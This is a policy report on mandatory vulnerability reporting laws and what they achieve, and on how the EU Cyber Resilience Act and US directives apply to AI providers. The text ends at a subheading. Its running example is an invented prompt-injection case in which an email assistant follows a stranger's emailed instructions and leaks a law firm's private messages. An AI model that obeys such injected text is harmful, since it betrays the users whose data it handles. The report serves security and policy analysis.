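# Mandatory Vulnerability Reporting by AI Providers and the Feedback It Creates

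## What a vulnerability report is and what a law can require

A vulnerability report is a message describing a weakness in a product, sent to the company that makes it or to a body that can pass the description on. Software companies have received such reports for decades, mostly from people who had no duty to send them, and for most of that time each company largely decided for itself what to do with them. Some laws now limit that choice. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to accept reports, act on them and tell the authorities about the most urgent weaknesses. Similar duties are beginning to apply to AI providers, the companies that develop an AI model or system and make it available to others.

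### An invented case

Suppose an AI provider sells an email assistant that reads a customer's inbox, drafts replies and can send them. A law firm uses it, so the firm is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a provider's AI model or system in its own work or product. On 3 March a researcher discovers that a stranger can make the assistant send them the firm's private messages by emailing the firm instructions, which the assistant follows as if its user had typed them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. On 20 March an attacker tries it on the law firm. The assistant complies, but the firm's mail filter happens to stop the outgoing message. On 2 April the attacker tries again, and the private messages get out.

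The flaw is the assistant's failure to keep a stranger's text separate from its user's instructions. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is the broadest term, and it also covers an assistant that writes abusive replies without any attacker involved. The email flaw is also a vulnerability, because someone could exploit it to break the system's security rules. It would be a vulnerability even if nobody had noticed it.

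The attacker's act on both dates was an exploitation. The event of 20 March was a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm but did not. The event of 2 April was an incident, because private messages reached an outsider. A single event can be both an exploitation and a near miss, since "exploitation" describes the attacker's act and "near miss" describes its outcome. An incident need not involve an attacker. For example, the assistant might send a confidential reply to the wrong client unprompted.

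*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, while Longpre, Zhu and colleagues use "incident" only for events that caused harm or broke a policy. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing laws, because actual harm is often what triggers a legal duty.

### Who finds flaws

The provider's own staff find many flaws, ideally before release. Longpre and Appel call this first-party evaluation in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Testers under contract to the provider are the second party, and researchers with no contract are the third. Users also find flaws by accident, and attackers search for them but have strong reasons not to report them.

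Outsiders' reports are still useful when a company does its own testing. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, writes in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) that makers "have no monopoly" on discovering weaknesses in their own products. Cybersecurity organisations in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom start from the same premise in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide they issued jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

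The case for outside reports is even stronger with general-purpose AI, since customers use the systems in ways the developer never considered. The email provider may have tested its assistant on ordinary office mail, but a law firm's inbox also contains messages from opposing parties, some of whom want to read the firm's files. The person who knows about the flaw may not be a customer. Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones, so a researcher who has tested only a rival's assistant may already know about it.

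A company does not automatically learn of flaws that outsiders find. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on consumer products in general, in which people who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI users behave similarly, the law firm or an app company will often hear of a flaw before the AI provider does, and the provider will hear of it only if someone passes the news along. The duties discussed here fall on companies, and CERT/CC writes in *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* that it knows of no requirement for finders to report anything to the maker.

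### Five duties, and one phrase for all of them

A law can require a company to keep a channel open for vulnerability reports, handle the reports it receives, notify an authority, warn users and other affected companies, and publish information about vulnerabilities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (available on EUR-Lex) contains a version of each requirement. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include some AI systems, though whether they include others is debatable.

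An open channel gives the researcher of 3 March somewhere to write. Under the Act, a manufacturer must name a single point of contact that users can easily identify, and may not limit users to automated tools. It must also give a contact address for vulnerability reports and have a disclosure policy, which is a public statement of how to report a flaw and what the reporter can expect.

A company could meet that duty without reading the reports it receives, so handling vulnerabilities is a separate duty. The Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risk they pose, throughout the product's support period. This period is at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time.

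Most people probably take mandatory reporting to mean notifying an authority. The Act requires this only for severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. A manufacturer that becomes aware of either has 24 hours to send a first warning to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

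The same two triggers require the manufacturer to warn affected users, and sometimes all users. If it is too slow, the CSIRT may warn them instead. A separate provision requires a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and to share any fix it has developed. This provision does not require the manufacturer to tell a competitor whose assistant has the same weakness, because the competitor is not a component maker.

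Finally, once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publicly disclose what the vulnerability was, which products it affected, how severe it was and what users should do. In justified cases it may delay disclosure until users have had the chance to install the update.

In practice, "mandatory reporting" can refer to any of these duties. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires US federal agencies to publish a disclosure policy, which is a duty to receive reports. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, as Wei and Heim describe it, requires service providers to open a channel for users' complaints and to report illegal content to the government. The EU's AI Act creates a duty to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. The statement "AI providers must now report vulnerabilities" is therefore close to meaningless without details of who must tell whom,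 and about what.

A company can be under one of these duties and free of the others. Manufacturers have had to send the EU notifications since 11 September 2026, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. Most of the Act's other duties depend on a later date. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations* that a product sold before 11 December 2027 is generally exempt from the Act unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date, but that the reporting obligations apply to it anyway. Those obligations also continue after the support period, when the duty to handle vulnerabilities has ended. For an old product, a manufacturer may therefore have to tell the authorities about an attack on a weakness that the Act does not require it to fix.

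The duties also depend on one another. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers don't have to search old products for problems. A company with no working channel for receiving reports learns of fewer problems and so has less to notify. A notification duty on its own therefore falls most heavily on companies that already accept reports.

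### Why an incident duty starts later

In the email case, the trigger the law uses determines when the provider's duty to report begins. If the law requires a report of every known vulnerability, the duty begins on 3 March, assuming the researcher writes that day. If it requires a report only of incidents in the narrow sense, the duty begins on 2 April at the earliest, thirty days later, when the private messages have already gone. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on active exploitation falls between the two, since on a plain reading the attack of 20 March meets it. The assistant carried out the attacker's instruction inside the firm's system, even though the mail filter protected the firm from the consequences. The provider would still have to learn of the attack, and the law firm might see no reason to mention a message that its filter stopped.

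EU law blurs this distinction somewhat. The Act counts an incident as severe if it harmed, or was "capable of" harming, a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, so some events that did no damage qualify. But an event must still have occurred, so a weakness that nobody has yet used is not an incident, however dangerous it is.

Legislators have reasons for waiting. A duty to report every weakness could send the authority more reports than it can handle, and a central store of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, a risk that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge for reporting systems in general. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that mandatory reporting there generally covers severe harm such as deaths and serious injuries.

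When the duty to report begins at serious harm, the authority sees very little. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, which Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow similar proportions, but if they do, such a duty would miss most of what there is to learn. Voluntary reports can fill some of the gap. According to the European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, anyone, including manufacturers, may notify a CSIRT or ENISA of any vulnerability, exploited or not.

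### Disclosure, numbering and coordination

These laws build on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice that security researchers and companies worked out between them. Whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* breaks the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix. The maker is told first because announcing a flaw that has no remedy helps attackers more than users. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, since an attacker may find it independently, and CISA and its partners warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. In the email case, the researcher would write to the provider on 3 March and agree on a publication date. The provider would reproduce the behaviour and change the assistant,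 the researcher would check the change, and both would then publish.

According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed cybersecurity vulnerability, and partner organisations around the world assign and publish the records. Each record has a unique number, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* says lets several parties discuss and share information about a specific vulnerability. CISA and its partners want makers to assign numbers to vulnerabilities they find themselves as well as to those that outsiders report, and to state the root cause in the record. The catalogue is for security flaws, so a chatbot's dangerous advice on mental health has no obvious place in it.

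Some cases are too large or too contentious for two parties to settle alone. A coordinator passes a report to all affected parties and helps to time its publication; CERT/CC's *Coordinator* likens the role to a relay or an information broker. National CSIRTs, commercial disclosure platforms and CERT/CC itself do this work. Finders turn to a coordinator when they are new to the process, when the maker disputes the finding, or when many makers share the weakness. If the injected text worked on four companies' assistants, a researcher without a coordinator would have to negotiate four publication dates, and the first company to publish would expose the other three. Even a coordinator may be unable to identify everyone affected by an AI weakness. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard way of training models, but could not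 say whom to notify because no single company owned the method and there was no easy way to tell which products relied on it.

### Feedback

For the purpose of judging these laws, feedback is information from use that changes a system, a practice or a rule. A report that is closed without leading to any such change has produced no feedback. The provider, other companies and an authority can all receive the information. After the email case, the provider might change how its assistant treats incoming text and add a test for the problem to its release checks. A rival might run the same test on its own product, and the law firm might stop the assistant from sending anything without a person's approval. An authority that received several similar notifications might issue guidance or revise a rule that did not cover the problem.

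The duties to keep a reporting channel and handle reports help the provider learn. The Cyber Resilience Act (EUR-Lex) also requires manufacturers to document the vulnerabilities they learn of, including relevant information from third parties, and to update their risk assessments where applicable. CISA and its partners go further, advising companies to look for other weaknesses of the same class and to tell senior management when a class keeps recurring. Notification informs the authority, but Wei and Heim stress that someone must investigate, classify and analyse a report before anything changes, and they judge this process immature in AI.

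Other companies depend on warnings and publication to learn about vulnerabilities, and they seem to receive the least information. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

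## What reporting duties in software and product security have achieved

Laws and directives that require organisations to accept vulnerability reports have created many new reporting channels. When organisations staff these channels properly, outsiders use them, and the organisations fix most of the valid flaws reported. It is much harder to say whether these duties have made products safer, because disclosure practice was already improving before legislators acted. Most available figures are for policies and patches, since nobody can count the attacks that a fix prevented.

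### From secrecy to deadlines

For much of the 1990s, software makers treated a reported weakness as a private matter. CERT/CC passed reports on to them and generally didn't publish the details until a fix existed, so a company could take as long as it liked. Some researchers lost patience and published their findings without warning, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. This put pressure on makers to fix the weaknesses but left users exposed until they did.

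Publication deadlines were the compromise. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, set a limit of 90 days when it started in 2014, and 90 days has since become the usual reference point. A deadline gives the maker a reason to act quickly, and users will often have a fix by the time the details come out. According to *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), makers now generally acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours and often take between 30 and 90 days to resolve it. If the maker does nothing, the researcher can stay silent, ask an industry or government body for help, or publish without the maker's agreement.

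Two international standards describe this practice. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how a company receives vulnerability reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, which dates from 2013, covers the internal work of checking a report, finding the cause, and developing and testing a fix. Neither standard is legally binding by itself, but legislators draw on them. Under the UK's rules for connected products, for example, complying with parts of ISO/IEC 29147 is one way to meet the duty to publish a contact point.

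Companies began adopting disclosure policies voluntarily before laws required them, so the number of policies that exist after a law takes effect is weak evidence of how many the law caused. Panesar and colleagues also track 48 companies that make connected devices for businesses, a market that the UK's consumer law does not target, and 44 of them have a disclosure policy. Business customers, unlike most consumers, presumably ask about security before they buy.

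### US federal agencies

The most detailed record of a duty to receive vulnerability reports comes from US federal agencies. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, issued in September 2020, gave them 180 days to publish a disclosure policy (ITPro, *CISA launches security bug reporting program*). The law requires agencies to comply with such directives, according to a notice on the draft from DHS, CISA's parent department.

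The directive tries to remove reasons for not reporting vulnerabilities. CISA argues that a person who cannot find an official address may search for the personal contact details of an agency's security staff, or may decide that reporting is not worth the effort. In its explanation of the draft, CISA (2019) wrote that anyone who finds a problem must be able to report it, and that an agency may ask the reporter to keep quiet only for a reasonable time. It also promised that reports would be used only for defence and would not enter the process by which the government decides whether to keep a vulnerability secret for its own use. Agencies must eventually cover all their internet-accessible systems. They must also regularly send CISA figures, including the number of valid reports, the age of open reports and the time taken to send a first reply (CISA, 2024).

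While drafting the directive, CISA noticed that many agencies had no formal way to receive reports and no plan for handling them, so in July 2021 it launched a shared platform. A contractor screens each report, corresponds with the researcher and passes valid findings to the agency. By December 2022 the contractor had reviewed 4,091 separate submissions and judged 1,330 of them valid (about a third), according to CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023). Agencies had fixed 1,119 of the valid ones (84%), in 38 days on average. That average presumably leaves out the 211 flaws still open, so the true average is probably somewhat higher.

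CISA also compared agencies before and after they joined the platform. In the quarter before joining, the average agency received 3 reports, of which 1 was valid. In the quarter after, it received 70, of which 16 were valid. The directive's deadline for publishing a policy had passed before the platform opened, so these agencies should already have had policies before they joined. The Department of Labor told CISA that researchers had given its policy hardly any attention until it joined. Publishing a policy seems to have produced few reports, and most of the increase came from making the agency visible to researchers who were already looking for systems to test.

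The comparison probably overstates the platform's effect a little. Researchers find the easy flaws first, so an agency's first quarter is likely to be unusually busy, and a few large agencies could dominate the average. Some of the effect is also due to the directive, because CISA built the platform to help agencies comply with it. Still, these caveats can't fully explain a twentyfold difference.

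According to CISA's report, some outside submissions also revealed vulnerabilities on federal systems that existing scanning tools had missed and that attackers were known to be using elsewhere. The contractor also screened 2,761 submissions that it did not validate, and someone has to pay for that screening when a rule requires agencies to receive reports. The National Labor Relations Board, a small agency, said that it does not have large teams and valued the platform for doing the initial work.

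### The UK's law on connected products

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act applies to private companies, wherever they are based, that sell connected consumer products such as cameras, speakers and door locks in the UK. Its rules took effect on 29 April 2024 and made the UK the first country to require vulnerability disclosure from makers of these products, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024). A manufacturer must publish a contact point for reports and say when a reporter can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates. Separate rules ban weak default passwords and require the manufacturer to say how long it will provide security updates. None of these rules requires the manufacturer to fix a reported flaw.

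The best evidence on adoption comes from an annual survey by Panesar and colleagues at the consultancy Copper Horse. The share of manufacturers with a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities rose from 9.7% in 2018, the survey's first year, to 27.1% in 2022. It fell to 24.0% in 2023, when the researchers greatly expanded their list of manufacturers, then rose to 35.6% in 2024 and 40.5% (199 of 491) in 2025.

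Adoption rose by almost 12 points in the year the law took effect, the largest jump in the series, but this only brought it to about where it had been heading before the rules applied. In 2022 the researchers had extended the existing trend and projected slightly under 40% for 2025. They got the same answer when they repeated the exercise in the next two years for their original group of manufacturers. The law may still have had an effect. Parliament passed the Act in December 2022, and the government had recommended disclosure policies in a code of practice as early as 2018, so some manufacturers probably prepared in advance. In that case, the earlier trend already includes part of the law's effect.

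The content of the policies is better evidence that the Act had an effect than the number of policies is. The Act requires timelines, which a company writing a policy for its own reasons could easily leave out. The share of manufacturers with both a policy and timelines more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and was 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the Act by name. Many of the new adopters don't use the two standard web addresses where researchers look first. Panesar and colleagues suspect that these companies are adopting policies to comply with the law, since some of the policies are in the legal section of the website.

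Changes in the list of manufacturers account for little of the latest rise, though they could distort the figures. In 2025 the researchers removed 35 companies and added 68, of which only 16 had a policy. Among the manufacturers that stayed on the list, 24 gained a policy and 5 lost one, which is enough to explain about four of the five points gained that year.

A comparison between countries ought to help separate the law from the trend. The researchers check the manufacturers of the most popular connected products at large retailers, and count how many have a reporting channel:

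| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 73% | 86% | +13 |
| Rest of Europe | 61% | 77% | +16 |
| United States | 45% | 78% | +32 |

The UK has the highest share in both years, as one would expect if its law works, but it gained the least in the second year. Part of the American gain probably comes from a change in sampling. The researchers capped each retailer's list at 15 manufacturers in 2025, whereas Walmart's list had 29 the year before, and the less popular brands that dropped out are less likely to have a policy. The UK law may also have raised the figures everywhere, because a web page written for British customers is available to American ones too. Some manufacturers may have been preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. These samples can't be used to determine how much each factor contributed.

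Other surveys are inconclusive. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* describes a survey of 75 makers of popular devices, which found that 28% lacked an easily discoverable security contact. That is far better than the global result, which suggests that well-known brands do better than the rest of the market. The UK government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT Infographic Summary of manufacturer survey* summarizes a survey that asked companies before the deadline whether they expected to comply. Only 33 took part, far fewer than the government had hoped, and companies that didn't respond may well not comply with the rules either.

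All of these surveys measure whether a reporting channel exists, not whether it works. The kitchen appliance maker Tefal printed the address of its disclosure policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the address led to an error page. In 2018 a researcher used the City of York Council's advertised reporting programme to warn that its bin collection app exposed other users' personal data. The council announced a data breach and reported the researcher to the police, who concluded that no offence had taken place. Panesar and colleagues describe both cases. No one appears to have counted how many reports the UK law has generated or how many flaws manufacturers have fixed as a result.

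### Medical devices

The United States has a stricter duty for medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A company that wants to sell such a device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure. It must also provide updates on a regular cycle for ordinary vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

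The FDA can refuse an application that lacks these things, which keeps the device off the market. This is a much stronger incentive than the risk that a British regulator will notice a missing web page. But it works slowly, because section 524B covers applications submitted from 29 March 2023 onwards and hospitals keep equipment for many years. Most of the devices at patients' bedsides therefore came to market under the older rules. There seems to be no public before-and-after count for section 524B like the one for the UK law, and its results are largely unknown for now.

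### Does the threat of publication speed up fixes?

A contact point is of little use if the company ignores the reports it receives. Defenders of disclosure deadlines have long argued that companies fix flaws faster when they know the public will hear about them. The best-known test of this is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), which combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. A later version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), appeared in *Information Systems Research*.

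The researchers used survival analysis, a method that medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Applied to vulnerabilities, it estimates the chance that a maker who has not yet released a patch will do so at any given moment. It can include vulnerabilities that were still unpatched when the data ended, which a simple average of patching times would have to leave out. They could compare vulnerabilities that the public knew about with ones that only the maker knew about, while allowing for differences such as severity.

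The 2006 version found that disclosure made makers 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies with closed code. Makers were slower when CERT/CC had not handled the vulnerability. Arora and colleagues thought this might be because the centre had good contacts with makers and its analysis was valuable. If so, a coordinator speeds up fixes by means other than threats.

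One reason for caution is that the data cover 2001 to 2003, when few companies had a disclosure programme and companies were easier to embarrass. Nobody assigned vulnerabilities to secrecy or publicity at random, so the ones that became public early may also have differed in ways the records don't show. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the same dataset without adjusting for differences between the two groups and got curves that go against the popular belief that publicity makes software makers respond faster. The curves don't refute the result, because the statistical model is meant to adjust for those differences, but they do mean that the result depends on the model being right.

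Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, applied survival analysis to data from the US National Vulnerability Database, the US government's computer emergency team and the vendors' own websites. They concluded that vendors patch faster under legislative pressure. This is encouraging for supporters of regulation, but the finding covers legal pressure in general and doesn't isolate the effect of reporting duties.

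Publicity may have much less effect on the organisations that have to install the patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* summarises a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. When someone published working attack code before a patch existed, attackers gained a head start and companies did not treat the fix as more urgent. This is compatible with the finding of Arora and colleagues, who studied how makers respond to the threat of publicity, while Kenna and Cyentia looked mainly at what happens in corporate networks once attack code is public.

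If Arora and colleagues are right, makers fix a flaw faster when the public knows about it. A confidential notification to an authority doesn't inform the public, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires publication only after an update is available. Under the newer laws, the pressure on makers therefore still comes mostly from researchers and their publication deadlines. A law can support that pressure by guaranteeing researchers' right to publish, as the US directive does by ruling out indefinite secrecy.

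### Exploited vulnerabilities and the duty to patch

A patch protects a system only once it is installed. In November 2021 CISA began publishing a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and a companion directive, BOD 22-01, ordered federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date. CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* explains that 2022 alone brought over 25,000 new vulnerabilities, that attackers never use most of them, and that organisations with limited staff should start with the ones attackers do use. The duty falls on users of software rather than its makers, but the catalogue shows what an authority can do with information about exploitation.

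*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) is a Bitsight study of more than a million organisations. Bitsight scans the internet for vulnerable systems, and the study covered the roughly one-fifth of the catalogue's flaws that it could detect from outside. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed vulnerability and 621 days to fix an unlisted one.

The catalogue alone can't explain most of that gap. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample had the highest severity rating, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations fix severe flaws faster whether or not they are listed. Listing made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity. But organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast if they were listed, and flaws one step below critical 1.8 times as fast, so severity doesn't explain the whole gap either. CISA lists only flaws that attackers are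 using, however, and security staff would hear about many of those attacks without CISA. Organisations fixed listed flaws about 2.5 times as fast if ransomware gangs had used them, which suggests that fear of an attack has a large effect of its own.

A better test compares organisations that had to meet the deadlines with those that did not. Federal agencies, which had to meet them, fixed 63% more of the listed vulnerabilities on time than other organisations, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met the deadline 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%. Across all organisations, 40% of fixes were on time.

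I would not read the whole 15 points as an effect of the directive.

Federal agencies are mostly large, and Edwards found that larger organisations fix listed flaws faster whether or not anyone orders them to. The comparison also has no baseline from before the catalogue existed. It is still probably the best available evidence that a duty with a deadline changes behaviour. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reported that BOD 22-01 made agencies report their progress but did not penalise them for missing a deadline. CISA credits the catalogue with significantly faster federal patching, according to SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA’s KEV Catalog Initiative*, though CISA is judging its own programme.

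More recent figures are less encouraging. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* describes an analysis by the security company Qualys of over a billion records of fixes for listed flaws at 10,000 organisations. Organisations dealt with 6.5 times as many vulnerabilities as in 2022, yet the share of critical ones still open after seven days rose from 56% to 63%. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports that 45% of the European IT service providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. AI has made flaws easier to find, and Zorz writes that triage, coordination and repair are now the slow steps.

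CISA has responded with a new directive, BOD 26-04, which tells agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities rapidly and lets them defer the others (CISA, 2026). Agencies must consider whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether the attack can be automated and how much damage it would do. The shortest deadline is now three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. When attackers began to exploit flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, CISA gave agencies until 29 October to act, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 October in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

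### What carries over to AI

The duty to keep a reporting channel open carries over to AI most easily, because it does not depend on the kind of flaw reported. It could also affect many companies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no reporting channel. The American experience suggests that requiring these companies to publish an address would bring in few reports by itself. A shared platform with paid screeners might bring in many more, but most of them would probably be invalid.

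Requirements to state timelines and report figures should transfer to AI providers too. An AI provider can promise to acknowledge a report within two days as easily as a maker of door locks can. Time to first reply and the number of valid reports mean much the same for an AI system as for a website, provided the provider and the reporter agree on what counts as valid.

The repair figures are harder to apply to AI models. When CISA says that agencies fixed 84% of valid reports in 38 days, it assumes that a flaw is either open or closed. Piao and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether AI models can be "patched" in this sense. Suppose the provider of the email assistant retrains its model, and the stranger's instructions now work one time in fifty instead of half the time. The law firm is safer, but an attacker can send fifty emails and expect about one to work. A law requiring the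 provider to fix the flaw within 90 days would need to specify whether this reduction counts as a fix.

Publication deadlines make less sense for the same reason. They work by putting pressure on a company that could supply a fix. Piao and colleagues recount that another group of researchers reported a weakness in several commercial language systems and got little response, and that most of the providers left it unfixed at the time. A deadline might have shamed a provider that was merely slow. If no reliable fix exists, publication still has some value, because deployers can protect themselves in other ways. But it also helps attackers for longer, since no patch will arrive.

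The exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue depends most heavily on patches. Edwards explains that CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, evidence that attackers are using it, and an available remedy. Many AI flaws would lack a CVE number or a remedy. The measurements would also be hard to reproduce for AI. Bitsight can scan the internet for outdated software, but an outsider usually has to attack a company's AI assistant to learn whether it still obeys a particular kind of injected text.

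Many AI providers have an advantage over most software makers because they run their models on their own servers. A change reaches every customer at once, with no 174-day wait for installation. Federal agencies repairing their own websites were in a similar position, which may partly explain why 38 days was enough. Providers lose this advantage when they release a model for others to download, because the owners of old copies can keep using them as long as they like, and the provider may not know who those owners are.

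## Which laws oblige AI providers to report

An AI provider's duty to report depends on how customers get its product, how much computing power went into its model and where it does business. Of the laws in force in late 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act probably covers the most companies because it applies to companies of any size, but it leaves out many services used only through a browser. The reporting duties written for AI fall mostly on the developers of the largest models. No EU or US law described here requires a provider to report a flaw to an authority merely because it knows about the flaw.

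### When an AI product falls under the Cyber Resilience Act

Under the text that the European Parliament and the Council adopted, a product with digital elements can be software or hardware, and it includes any remote data processing by the manufacturer that the product needs for one of its functions. Components sold separately also count. The text covers a product only if it can connect to a device or network and a company supplies it as part of a business, even if free of charge.

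This definition doesn't mention AI, so much depends on how the European Commission interprets it. The Commission approved guidance on the Act, C(2026) 5252, on 27 July 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide, *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, formal adoption has to wait for translations, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidance applies the idea of remote processing to a banking app, a thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a mobile network. None of these is a chatbot, so AI providers have to reason by analogy for now. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may address the overlap between this Act and the AI Act later.

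The main test is where the software runs. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), apps that users download and install are products, and so are browser extensions. A web application used only through a browser is not a product, unless it supports how another product works. The Act applies if the law firm in the opening case installs its email assistant as a browser extension, but generally not if staff open it as a website, even though the same model runs on the same servers and is vulnerable to the same injected text.

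Most of a chatbot app's work happens on the provider's servers. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an article by a security consultancy, sets out the three conditions under which such processing is part of the product:

- It takes place at a distance.
- The product could not perform one of its functions without it.
- The manufacturer developed the software, or someone else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

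A provider's own model meets all three conditions when the provider's app depends on it for any function, even a minor one. For example, a note-taking app with a button for AI summaries would bring its maker's own summarising model within the Act. This applies even if the provider rents the servers from another company.

The Commission does not count a manufacturer's internal systems, such as its personnel software and the tools it uses to build and test code, as part of the product. By the same logic, the computers on which a provider trains its models are probably not part of the app. The provider could still have to report a break-in there if the attacker tampers with what users receive. A recital of the Act gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel for security updates.

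#### Models that other companies build on

Many companies build their apps on someone else's model. CMS's *AI in every product* explains that such a company is the manufacturer if it sells the result under its own name, whether it uses the model through a provider's API or downloads an open one. The AI provider's servers are not the app's remote data processing, because the app company had no part in developing them. The company must treat the model as a dependency and assess the risk, much as SCHUTZWERK advises for storage rented from a third party.

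As a result, the duty to notify can fall on the company that knows less. If attackers exploit a weakness in the model through the app, the app company must notify the authorities. The AI provider, usually the only company that can change the model, may have no duty under the Act.

A provider becomes a manufacturer if it sells a model as a component, such as a speech model that a toymaker installs in its toys. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, may not count as software when sold alone, because the Act defines software as computer code. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* says this generally means either instructions that a processor executes directly or source code that a programmer writes. Weights are neither, since a separate program has to load them and do the calculations.

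The doubt has limited practical effect because a model sold for installation usually comes with code to run it. CMS also treats AI models as components without discussing the point. Model files can themselves contain code, and CMS mentions that security researchers found around 100 models on one large repository that executed malicious code when loaded.

#### Open weights

Some providers let anyone download their weights for free. The Act treats free and open-source software leniently, so these providers' obligations depend on whether they release the weights commercially. According to Orrick's description of the guidance, software that the publisher gives away is not on the market unless the publisher uses it to make money from other products or services, or demands personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Selling support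 or training separately does not put the software on the market.

A company that offers both a free and a paid version is a "steward" of the free one. Stewards have lighter duties, but CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* says a steward that contributes engineering work must report actively exploited vulnerabilities it becomes aware of.

Many open-weight models may not qualify as open-source in this sense, which requires public source code and a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute the software. Some AI licences forbid particular uses, and many providers do not publish their training code. A provider whose model does not qualify is then subject to the general test of commercial activity, which a free product can meet. A provider that forbids harmful uses in its licence could therefore have more duties than one that allows every use. The Commission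 would need to address AI models specifically to settle which of them qualify.

#### What triggers a notification

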